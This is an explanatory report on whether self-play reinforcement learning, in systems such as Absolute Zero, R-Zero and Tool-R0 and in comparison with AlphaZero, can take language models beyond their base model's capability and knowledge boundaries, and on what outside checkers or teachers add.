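# Can self-play without external data take a language model beyond what its base model knows, and what do outside teachers add?

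## How self-play training works and what a knowledge boundary is

Self-play trains a model on practice that it produces for itself. AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It needed no human games because the rules alone determine who has won. Researchers have since applied the idea to large language models. A model writes problems, the same model or a copy of it tries to solve them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model according to the results. The method is appealing partly because people who can write good problems with reliable answers are scarce and expensive, while a model can keep producing problems for as long as someone pays for the computing.

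Researchers disagree about how far self-play can take a language model. The rules of Go fully determine how to win, but a language model that sets its own problems has only what it learned in earlier training, plus whatever checks its answers. If its test scores rise afterwards, it may have gained a new ability, or it may have become more reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

### Base models and learning from checked answers

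A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. It writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on another. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first set the weights by pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In this report, the *base model* is the model before the training under discussion begins, whether it has had only pretraining or considerable further training.

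Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems whose answers a program can check. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer. A verifier returns 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise, without grading the reasoning. For code, the verifier runs a set of tests. Training then changes the model's weights to raise the average reward, without using worked solutions.

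To turn these ones and zeros into changes of the weights, the algorithm needs to know whether an attempt did better or worse than usual. The common answer is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which a team at the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the "workhorse" of such training. GRPO samples a group of G attempts at one problem and gives attempt i an *advantage*:

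$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm then makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clipping rule removes the incentive to shift any token's probability too far in one update. An optional penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy, though many implementations omit it. After the update, the model should be slightly more likely to solve this problem, and possibly similar ones.

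The same calculation for other results shows which problems the model learns the most from. The last column is the sum of the absolute values of all eight advantages.

| Correct out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.9 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
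| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

If p is the share of correct attempts, the total is 16√(p(1 − p)), which is highest at p = 0.5. The peak is flat, so two correct attempts out of eight still give 87% of the maximum. The ends of the table matter more, because the advantage is zero when every attempt earns the same reward. *RePO* (2025) points out that this happens most with problems that are much too easy or much too hard. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail in about two groups out of three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), and the model learns nothing from those groups. At a 50% success rate, fewer than one group in a hundred has eight identical results.

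### One round of Absolute Zero

A self-play loop needs a supply of moderately difficult problems that get harder as the model improves. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model is both the *proposer*, which writes problems, and the *solver*, which attempts them. All the problems concern short Python programs.

In each round, the proposer receives a few earlier problems and an instruction to write something different, then produces a program and an input. The system runs the program in Python and records the output. It discards programs that crash, mention a forbidden module, or give different results on two runs. Each remaining program forms a triplet with its input and output, and the solver has to work out a missing part.

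In one task that Zhao and colleagues print, a program takes a list and a number k and returns the length of the longest unbroken stretch containing at most k different values. Given the list 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and k = 2, it returns 4. In a *deduction* task, the solver sees the program and the input and must predict the 4. In an *abduction* task, it sees the program and the 4 and must find an input. Any input that gives 4 counts, such as four fives with k = 1, because Python checks the solver's answer by running the program on it. In an *induction* task, the proposer takes an existing program and writes ten inputs and a short message about the program. The solver sees the message and half of the input-output pairs, and must write a program that also gets the hidden half right.

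The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one in the proper format and −1 for a malformed one. This is a *grounded reward*, because it rests on what the program does when Python runs it. To score the proposer, the system lets the solver try each new problem several times (eight, in the published runs) and takes the average success rate s:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

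The proposer's reward is 0.5 when the solver succeeds in four of eight attempts, 0.75 when it succeeds in two, and 0.875 when it succeeds in one. Zhao and colleagues describe the target as moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward for a problem the solver gets right only once. Sampling noise weakens this preference for hard problems, because the solver often fails all eight attempts at a very hard problem, and the proposer then gets nothing. On average, a problem with a true success rate of p yields a reward of (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is largest when p is about 26%. Other designs target moderate difficulty directly. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a self-play system that trains small models to call software tools, gives the full difficulty reward when the solver's success rate is between 25% and 75%, and reduces it gradually outside that range.

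The round ends with one update to the shared weights, covering both roles. Unlike GRPO, Absolute Zero uses a single attempt per problem in the solver's update and compares its reward with the average for the same role and task type across the batch. Above-average attempts still gain probability and below-average ones still lose it, but a correct answer to an easy problem counts as much as a correct answer to a hard one of the same type.

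The main result is for Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open Alibaba model with about seven billion weights, specialised for programming. Self-play raised its combined score on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. This was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems, which used 57,000 of them. In coding alone, the lead was 0.3 points. The mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though self-play used only programming puzzles, but three of the models trained on human-selected mathematics problems still scored higher there. Training the proposer accounted for only a small part of the gain in a test on the general-purpose 7B model. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the proposer without training it, the solver improved by 5.6 points, compared with 7.0 for the full system.

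### What "zero data" leaves in

Zhao and colleagues gave the loop a single hand-written example, a function that returns its input unchanged, and they note that the model could have started without it. So the loop needed no external task data, but it still depended on a great deal of human work. The model had learned Python from code in its pretraining text. People wrote the prompts, which they used to request puzzles that need long multi-step reasoning and to suggest trees, heaps, recursion and dynamic programming. People also chose the three task types, the forbidden modules and the requirement that programs be deterministic. The loop also relied on the Python interpreter, which gives the right output for any program that runs, even when the model would have got it wrong.

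Pretraining visibly influences what a proposer writes. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 questions from each of several leading models without showing them any examples, and mapped the questions by meaning. The models' questions fell in markedly different regions. When the prompts drew on a pool of 175 existing tasks as seeds, the questions moved towards that pool and mostly became more varied. The best seeding method reached an effective number of 29.1 distinct kinds of question, compared with 12.0 for the most varied model without seeds. The comparison involved no training, so it is evidence only about where a self-play loop starts.

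Tool-R0 also claims to use zero data, but in a different sense. Its users specify a weighted list of domains, the number of tools available and the number of calls a solution should need. The proposer writes the request, the menu of tools and the correct call. Programs check that the answer is well formed and consistent with the menu, but "correct" means matching the proposer's call, whereas Absolute Zero determines the correct answer by running Python. The starting models were also instruction-tuned. Zhao and colleagues report that a larger model in the same Qwen2.5 Instruct line was trained on a million supervised examples and 150,000 reinforcement-learning pairs on top of pretraining.

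It helps, then, to sort self-play loops by what reaches them from outside while they run.

| Type of loop | Source of the problems | What decides whether an answer is right | What comes in from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly closed | The model | The model's own answers | Nothing beyond prompts and format rules |
| With a checker | The model | A code interpreter or proof checker | True results for whatever the checker can run |
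| With a corpus | The model, working from documents | Answers taken from the documents | Facts and subject matter |
| With target problems | People set the goals, and the model writes practice problems that lead towards them | Usually a checker | A direction |

R-Zero, a 2025 system that uses the majority vote among the solver's answers as the answer key, belongs in the top row. The weakness of this *self-consistency reward* is that if five out of eight attempts contain the same mistake, the solver is rewarded for it. Absolute Zero is a loop with a checker. Tool-R0 is close to the closed end because its programs test an answer's form and internal consistency. Evidence from one row of the table does not necessarily apply to another, and most of the self-play studies that Yu and colleagues surveyed are in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a program can do the checking.

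### Pass@k and the capability boundary

Zhao and colleagues scored their models on one answer per problem, built from the most probable token at each step. Such a score cannot show whether the base model would have found the solution on its third try, or its three-hundredth. For that, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give the standard way to estimate it. Draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

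$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over problems. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. Take the eight attempts from before, two of them correct. Pass@1 is 2/8 = 0.25. For pass@4, there are 70 ways to pick four attempts from eight and 15 ways to pick four from the six wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70 = 0.79. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ gives 0.68, and on average it comes out too low.

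A model can solve far more problems when it gets many attempts at each one than when it gets a single attempt. Codex, the programming model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of their 164 problems with one sample each and 70.2% at least once in a hundred samples. On one problem its success rate was 0.5% per attempt. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is about 39% in a hundred attempts and 99% in a thousand. The model was in some sense able to solve the problem, but a single attempt would almost never have shown it.

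Yue and colleagues use pass@k at large k to locate what they call the boundary of a model's reasoning capacity. This report calls it the *capability boundary*, the line between problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts and problems that it never solves. The line depends on k. Given astronomically many attempts, random typing would produce every proof and every program, so Yue and colleagues use values that a laboratory can practically run, such as 128 or 1,024. Even at these values, a model can reach a correct answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read a sample of the reasoning by hand, and they put more trust in programming problems, where a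 wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

### Three things "beyond the base model" can mean

The most modest gain is in reliability. A model that goes from solving a problem once in twenty attempts to twelve times in twenty is far more useful, but its pass@100 barely changes because it was already above 99%.

A stronger claim is that the trained model solves problems that the base model never solves, at any k that is practical to test. This means crossing the capability boundary, and it can happen without the model learning any new facts. If a solution has fifty steps and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds in about one attempt out of 70,000, so a test with 1,024 samples will nearly always show no successes. If the model gets each step right 98% of the time, the chain succeeds more than a third of the time. Enough added reliability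 on small steps can therefore show up as a new ability on long problems, which is one reason people can disagree about what a model has gained even when they look at the same results.

The strongest claim is that the trained model holds facts or methods that its base lacked. A model's *knowledge boundary* separates what its weights store from what they do not. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) proposes that a piece of knowledge lies inside the boundary if, for at least one phrasing of the question, the model's probability of answering correctly exceeds a threshold, which must be above one half. This standard is much stricter than pass@k, since something a model gets right once in a hundred tries is within its capability boundary but outside its knowledge boundary. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) also distinguishes the knowledge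 that a limited set of test questions brings out from the knowledge that the weights contain, so a model may fail a test only because of how the question was phrased. Human knowledge extends beyond both, and a teacher could potentially supply the part that a given model lacks.

A model can compute some of that missing knowledge. With an interpreter, it can find out what a program returns, and with a proof checker, it can in principle arrive at a theorem it never read. But no amount of practice on self-written puzzles will teach it the date of a treaty or the parameter names in a company's software interface. Methods fall in between, because people do reinvent techniques, though seldom quickly.

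In February 2026, Acikgoz and colleagues reported that their smaller models stopped improving after about three rounds of self-play. They suggested that the proposer and solver had settled into something like a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. They placed this equilibrium near a "knowledge boundary" that the two shared because both came from the same base model. They measured accuracy from round to round, so the boundary is a hypothesis about why accuracy stopped rising. For future work, they proposed adding a stronger *third-party teacher* to find persistent failures and supply the missing knowledge. The teacher could be a more capable language model or a *tool-backed oracle*, which relies on something like a search engine, a code interpreter or a mathematical solver for its answers. Whether this would help depends on why the small models stopped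 improving. If the proposer had run out of useful problems, new facts alone would do little for them.

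## The case that self-play only draws out what the base model holds

Tool-R0's small models stopped improving after about three rounds, possibly because they had used up what their base model held. Some researchers think self-play in general only moves probability towards good answers that the model could already produce. This process, called *sharpening*, can't improve the model further once it produces those answers reliably.

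### Training reinforces only what the model samples

The usual algorithms are *on-policy*, which means that they train the model on attempts that its current version has just written. A correct attempt gains probability, but a correct solution that the model never writes gains nothing. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, made this into a theorem about the model's *support*, the set of outputs to which it gives more than negligible probability. For the theorem, they count only correct responses and take "more than negligible" to mean anything above zero. If q(y | x) is the probability that the base model writes response y to prompt x, and π(y | x) is the same probability after training, then for every prompt

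$$\text{supp}(\pi(\cdot \mid x)) \subseteq \text{supp}(q(\cdot \mid x))$$

The base model could already produce every correct response that the trained model can produce. The proof goes one update at a time. Training starts from a copy of the base model, so at first the two models can produce the same responses. If a correct response has probability zero at some later step, the model never samples it. The update averages only over sampled responses, so, the argument goes, the probability of that response stays at zero. The same reasoning applies to every later step. As k grows, the trained model's pass@k therefore cannot settle at a higher value than the base model's.

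*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) argues that this limit still holds in Absolute Zero, where the model writes its own problems. The proposer and the solver both start as the base model and learn only from their own samples, so the proof applies to each. The proposer decides which problems the solver practises on, but the chance that the solver writes a given solution to a given problem depends only on how the solver's own updates work. The paper lists a few ways to get past the limit: add exploration that deliberately puts probability on new responses, train on data from elsewhere, or change the base model itself, for instance by giving it tools.

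The theorem depends on probabilities of exactly zero, which language models never assign. A model computes a raw score for every token and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero. Every finite string of tokens, including every correct proof, therefore has some positive probability. The theorem still holds for such a model, but it rules nothing out, because the supports of the base and trained models both contain every correct response, and both pass@k curves approach 1 as k grows without limit. Wu and colleagues acknowledged in the first version of their paper that real models have no exact zeros. They left the theorem out of a later version and wrote in its title that training "may or may not" escape its origin.

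The first version also has a bound for responses that are merely very unlikely. Suppose the base model gives a response y′ a probability of at most τ, and training has so far moved the model by no more than δ, measured by the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). After one more update,

$$\pi(y' \mid x) \le \gamma + (1-\gamma)\, e^{\beta}\left(\tau + \sqrt{2\delta}\right)$$

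where γ is the share of explicit exploration and β sets how strongly the update favours rewarded responses. Wu and colleagues conclude that unlikely responses stay unlikely. But with γ = 0, β = 1, τ = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.38, so the bound would let a response go from one in 10,000 to more than one in three. The proof relies on a general inequality that is loose for rare events. A direct calculation shows that a divergence of 0.01 can lift such a response to about 0.4% at most, before the last update multiplies it by up to e^β. That is a real restraint, though it still allows a fortyfold rise, and many training runs omit the KL penalty that would hold δ down.

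Chae and colleagues have a similar result for Absolute Zero, showing that each update can multiply the total probability of the unlikely responses by at most a constant C. They infer that this total stays negligible, but repeated increases compound. If C were 1.2, the bound would allow a total probability of one in 100,000 to reach 1 within 64 updates.

### When every attempt fails

The support argument survives only as a claim about how much sampling it takes to find correct responses. In the later version of their paper, Wu and colleagues consider an ideal algorithm that reweights the base model's responses exactly, favouring every correct response over every wrong one by the same factor. A factor of 100,000 would raise a success rate of one in 100,000 to about one in two. An unlimited factor would remove the wrong responses and leave the relative odds of the correct ones unchanged, which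 is almost literally "drawing out" what the base model holds. This ideal procedure never lowers pass@k, so it cannot explain why trained models lose some solutions in practice. Real algorithms fall short of it because they have to sample a correct response before they can favour it.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, spell out what happens when they do not. If all G attempts in a GRPO group fail, every advantage is zero, and the reward contributes nothing to the update:

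$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = 0$$

The term after A_i is the direction in which moving the model's weights makes attempt y_i more probable. Each of these directions is multiplied by zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, and a training run makes 8,000 attempts at it, in 1,000 groups of eight. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁸⁰⁰⁰ = 0.077, or about 8%. In the other 92% of runs, all 1,000 groups have zero advantages. The table gives the same calculation for other success rates.

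| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in a group of 8 | Chance of a success in 8,000 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | over 99.9% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 55% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.008% | 8% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | under 0.000001% | 0.0008% | 3 billion |

Wu and colleagues measured a small reasoning model that wrote about 10,000 tokens per attempt at mathematics problems. At that length, 300,000 attempts at a single problem take three billion tokens, and finding the solution yields only one group with a useful signal. Nor can one easily tell which problems are worth that much computation. If 8,192 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as one in 2,700 (at 95% confidence), or it could be one in a billion.

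The exact cancellation comes from comparing attempts at the same problem with one another. Absolute Zero instead compares each attempt with the average for its task type, so a failed attempt at a problem the solver never solves does get a negative advantage, and the update makes that attempt less probable. This helps little, because the freed probability spreads over everything else the model might write, nearly all of which is also wrong. The proposer also gets zero reward whenever the solver fails every attempt, so training steers it away from problems the solver can't solve.

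### Practice on one problem changes others

Even when no response has a probability of exactly zero, the support argument assumes that a response can't become more likely unless the model samples it. This would hold if the model stored a separate probability for each response. But a neural network computes all its probabilities from the same weights, so an update that favours one solution also changes the chances of others, including solutions to problems that never came up in training. In Absolute Zero, the proposer and solver share weights, so even the proposer's updates change the solver.

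This matters most for long solutions. Small gains in the reliability of each step compound over many steps, so practice on short problems can give a model a realistic chance of completing a fifty-step solution it has never sampled. Wu and colleagues suggest this kind of explanation for a few puzzle tasks, such as graph colouring, on which a trained model kept an advantage over its base model even when both were given many attempts. The base model may have been able to do the individual operations but seldom combined them correctly. They also suggest that training may simply have taught the model to write its answers in the format the checker accepts.

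Cai and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with ordinary RLVR on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on another, AIME 2025. The share of AIME problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 12.2% to 36.7%. Before training, its first-attempt score was only 20.3% on MATH500, a much easier test, so some of the gain may have come from finishing and formatting its answers properly. But across five models and three tests, the average change was −0.5 points. Shared weights can evidently also hurt a model, since an update that favours the solutions it samples may make the unsampled ones rarer.

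The sampling argument is therefore strongest for a problem unrelated to any easier one. If the solution depends on one unusual idea, and nothing else the model practises makes that idea more likely, the table above is a fair guide to how much sampling is needed to find it. The table can greatly overestimate the sampling needed when the solution is a long chain of familiar steps.

### A closed loop cannot gain information about the world

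Generalising cannot supply facts that the model never read. The *data-processing inequality*, a basic result of information theory, makes this precise. The mutual information I(Y; X) is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. If Z depends only on Y and random numbers unrelated to X, then I(Z; X) cannot exceed I(Y; X).

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply this to self-play. Let W_t be the model's weights after round t, and let X be what the model is supposed to learn. The model generates training data from its weights and random noise, and the training algorithm computes the next weights from the old ones and that data. The data contain nothing about X that the old weights lacked, so the new weights cannot hold more of it:

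$$I(W_{t+1}; X) \le I(W_t; X)$$

Wang and colleagues call this *Generative Containment*. They assume that neither generation nor training uses any signal about X from outside the weights. Under that assumption, containment holds in every round, for any way of writing problems and any training algorithm, however well the weights generalise.

Suppose a treaty could have been signed in any of 16 equally likely years, and pretraining has narrowed the model's choice to four. Identifying the year takes four bits of information, and the weights hold two of them. Whatever questions the model then writes for itself, its answer has at most a one in four chance of being right. Self-play might well teach it to name the same year every time, which would greatly improve its score on a consistency test, but its accuracy over many such facts would still be 25%.

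The assumption fits R-Zero, which relies on a majority vote, but not Absolute Zero, where Python checks the answers and the verdicts do not come from the model's weights. Wang and colleagues themselves name ground-truth verification as a signal that can add information. How much it adds depends on how often the solver succeeds. When the solver has an even chance of being right, the verdict adds up to one bit. When it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, the verdict is almost always the same and adds at most 0.0002 bits on average. Problems that the solver almost never gets right, which give GRPO no advantages, therefore also add almost no information.

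Under the Generative Containment theorem, a loop can keep all its information forever, so the theorem alone does not imply that performance will get worse. Wang and colleagues introduce their subject with a run in which accuracy peaked in the fourth of 15 rounds and later fell. The theorem does not cover that run, because the model's answers were checked against the true answers in a standard dataset.

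Wang and colleagues describe X as the "target capability" that the model is trying to acquire. This raises a deeper difficulty, because mutual information can be greater than zero only if X is uncertain. The product of two large numbers, the output of a given program and the truth of a theorem all follow from definitions. In information theory, someone who knows the definitions has no uncertainty about these answers, whether or not they can work them out. The rules of Go likewise determine perfect play, yet AlphaZero still had a great deal to learn. The inequality limits the facts that a closed loop can end up with, but not what it can compute from the facts it has. Wang and colleagues cite one attempt to fill this gap, a measure called *epiplexity*, which counts only the information that a learner with limited computing power can extract.

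### What a model can gain by judging its own answers

If the missing ingredient is computation, a closed loop still needs something to tell it which of its computations went well. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, propose that the model's own judgement can do this. They accept that a closed loop creates no information, and they attribute its gains to "hidden knowledge" that the model contains but has trouble putting into its answers. To get at this knowledge, the loop needs a *self-reward*, a score for responses that it can calculate from the base model alone. The score might be the model's confidence, the grade it gives when asked to mark an answer, or the probability it assigns to the whole response. Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that moves the model towards the response with the highest self-reward:

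$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_{y} \; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x; \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Even the simplest of these scores, the probability of the whole response, can favour an answer that the model would not normally write. Suppose the model starts with A 60% of the time and with B 40%. After A, it divides its probability equally among three continuations. After B, it writes one continuation 90% of the time. Picking the most probable token at each step gives a response that starts with A and has a probability of 20%, while the most probable response that starts with B has a probability of 36%. A response's probability is easy to compute once the response exists, but finding the most probable of all possible responses is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

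Huang and colleagues tested whether a model's more probable responses are also better. They drew 50 responses to each question from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable one. This often gave higher accuracy than picking the most probable token at each step. On the mathematics dataset MATH, the correct responses of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, had noticeably higher probabilities than its wrong ones. For some of the models and tasks, they then fine-tuned the model on the selected responses, and its performance improved significantly. This kind of training requires the search only once, whereas without it the model would have to draw 50 responses to every new question.

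The sampling limit appears in their theory as *coverage*, the probability that the base model places on high-quality responses. Fine-tuning on the best of many samples works if coverage is sufficient, since otherwise the best responses never appear among the samples. A reinforcement-learning variant that deliberately explores unusual responses can work without sufficient coverage. But the base model also defines the self-reward, so better exploration helps the model find the response that its base would rate highest, even if that response is wrong.

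How much a model can gain in this way depends on the difference between how well it judges answers and how well it produces them. Song and colleagues named this difference the *generation-verification gap* in *Mind the Gap* (2024). A common way to put the condition is that a model gains from judging its own answers only while it judges better than it generates. Taken literally, this asks for too much. Suppose that a share p of the model's answers are right, and that it accepts a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. The share of right answers among those it accepts is

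$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

which is larger than p whenever a is larger than b. Take a model that answers correctly 90% of the time but judges correctly only 70% of the time, so that a = 0.7 and b = 0.3. Of the answers it accepts, 95.5% are right. A judge can be less accurate than the generator and still help, as long as it accepts the model's right answers more often than its wrong ones.

Training tends to use up this advantage. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 40 are right, 40 contain mistakes the model recognises when it checks them, and 20 contain mistakes it misses. Training on the accepted answers moves the model towards 40 right answers out of 60, or 67%. The model accepts all the wrong answers that remain, so a and b are now equal, and another round of the same training achieves nothing. Majority voting has a similar end point. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and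 no wrong answer more than 30% of the time, it can train itself to be right every time. If a wrong answer is the most common one, the same procedure trains the model to stop giving the right answer.

These limits vary widely by subject. A model may be little better at checking facts than at recalling them, because checking the date of a treaty from memory takes the same knowledge as recalling it. In mathematics and programming, a solution is often much easier to check than to find, so the model can improve more by judging its own work. Running the programs in a Python interpreter can help it improve further still, because this can expose the 20 mistakes that the model would have missed, and progress is no longer limited by the model's ability to recognise a good answer.

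## The case that self-play can build new abilities by computation

Game-playing programs give the best reason to think that self-play can do more than draw out what a model has already learned. AlphaZero's network began with random weights, so it had learned nothing about chess, yet within hours of self-play it was beating the strongest chess programs. On the computational view, language models can gain abilities in a similar way, by working out the consequences of what they have already learned and training on the results.

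### Programs that taught themselves to play

Gerald Tesauro of IBM built an early example, TD-Gammon, at the start of the 1990s. It learned backgammon by playing against itself and came close to the level of the best human players, although its strongest versions also used board features that Tesauro designed by hand. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) groups TD-Gammon with Deep Blue and AlphaGo as advances that came from experiment and engineering, and notes that many theoretical questions about such systems remain open.

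AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, trained on human games before it played against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), by David Silver and colleagues, describes how its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play, used no human games, and beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) put its training at 4.9 million games over about three days. According to a summary of the paper, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 after 40 days of training, compared with 3,739 for the version that played Lee. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about three games in four, and a lead of 1,446 points would mean losing only about one in 4,000.

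Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then applied nearly the same method to three games. Their program, AlphaZero, overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. Once fully trained, it won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. Training was this fast because 5,000 specialised processors generated the games while 64 newer ones trained the network. During training, AlphaZero also discovered all 12 of the most popular human chess openings on its own and played them often.

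### How search stays ahead of the network

AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, a tree search explores many possible continuations (1,600 per move in AlphaGo Zero). It spends most of its effort on moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. The share of visits that each move receives gives a second set of move probabilities, **π**, and the program plays from those. When the game ends, the rules supply the result z. Training then reduces

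$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term makes the network better at predicting who will win, the second moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights θ small.

Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search finds that every reply to it loses and gives the sacrifice 60% of its visits. Training then moves the network's probability from 5% towards 60%. In the next similar position, the search starts with the sacrifice and can use its remaining effort to look further ahead. Unlike GRPO, which reinforces only what the model samples, AlphaZero can learn the sacrifice from the search even if it plays a different move in that game.

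The search can add information because the rules give exact results at the end of a game. Roughly speaking, the network first learns to judge positions near the end. A search from a slightly earlier position can then reach positions the network already judges well, so the network learns to judge the earlier position too, and this repeats back towards the opening. By the end of training, the network had learned enough for AlphaZero to outplay Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

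### Information for a learner with limited time

None of this breaks the data-processing inequality, since the rules of chess already determine the best move in every position. A short program could find it by *minimax*, which follows every line of play to the end and assumes that both sides choose their best moves. But a typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking just ten moves ahead for each player means checking about 10³¹ lines, which is too many to compute. AlphaZero did enough of this computation through self-play that it could then find good moves in a fraction of a second.

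Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, offer a way to measure what such a learner gains. They start from the idea of describing data in two parts. The first part is a program P that assigns probabilities to possible data, and the second is the extra bits needed to pick out the actual data X, given those probabilities. They admit only programs that finish within a time limit T, and choose the one with the shortest total description:

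$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

The length of the winning program, |P\*|, is the *epiplexity* of the data, the information an observer with that much time can learn from them. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, what still looks random to that observer. A million coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because "each side comes up half the time" is a very short program, but they have a million bits of entropy. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. A large collection of chess games has a lot of both.

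Both quantities can grow when a computer only follows fixed rules. A cryptographic random number generator, for example, might stretch a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy, but it looks like a million random bits to anyone without the time to search for the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that secure generators exist. Their theorem shows only that computation can create apparent randomness, which is no use to a learner. Their evidence that it can also create learnable structure comes mainly from experiments.

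In one experiment they used *cellular automata*, rows of 64 cells in which each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps and trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15 the models soon predicted almost perfectly and had little left to learn. With rule 30 they made no progress. With rule 54 they kept improving with more computing, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so neither the length of a program nor the computation needed to run it determines how much a learner can get from its output.

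A further test with rule 54 shows why the time limit matters. Finzi and colleagues trained some models to write out intermediate rows and others to predict the final row directly. At low computing budgets, the direct models did better, and they needed increasingly elaborate internal rules of thumb. Above a certain budget, the models that wrote out the steps suddenly did better, probably because they had enough compute to apply the simple rule repeatedly. The measured epiplexity then fell. On this account, AlphaZero's tens of millions of parameters are a collection of shortcuts for a player without enough compute to run minimax. Finzi and colleagues did not measure AlphaZero's epiplexity, so this is an interpretation, but it explains how a few hundred bytes of rules can produce so much worth learning.

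The measure does not account for usefulness. A self-play loop could teach a model a lot of structure from cellular automata without making it any better at mathematics.

### Problems that are easier to write than to solve

A language model can benefit from computation by writing a problem backwards from its answer. Suppose the proposer multiplies two primes, 1,009 and 2,003, and asks the solver to factor 2,021,027. A solver that tries the primes in order succeeds on the 169th, while the proposer needed only one multiplication. If the primes have 300 digits each, a computer can still multiply them in far less than a second, but no publicly known method lets ordinary computers recover them in a reasonable time. The proposer still knows the answer because it chose the factors first, so it can produce correct labels for problems much harder than any it can solve. The same method works in calculus,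 where a model can differentiate a complicated function and ask for the integral of the result.

Such labels also avoid the sampling limit on reinforcement learning. When the proposer has kept the answer, the loop can train the solver on it directly, even if the solver has never produced it.

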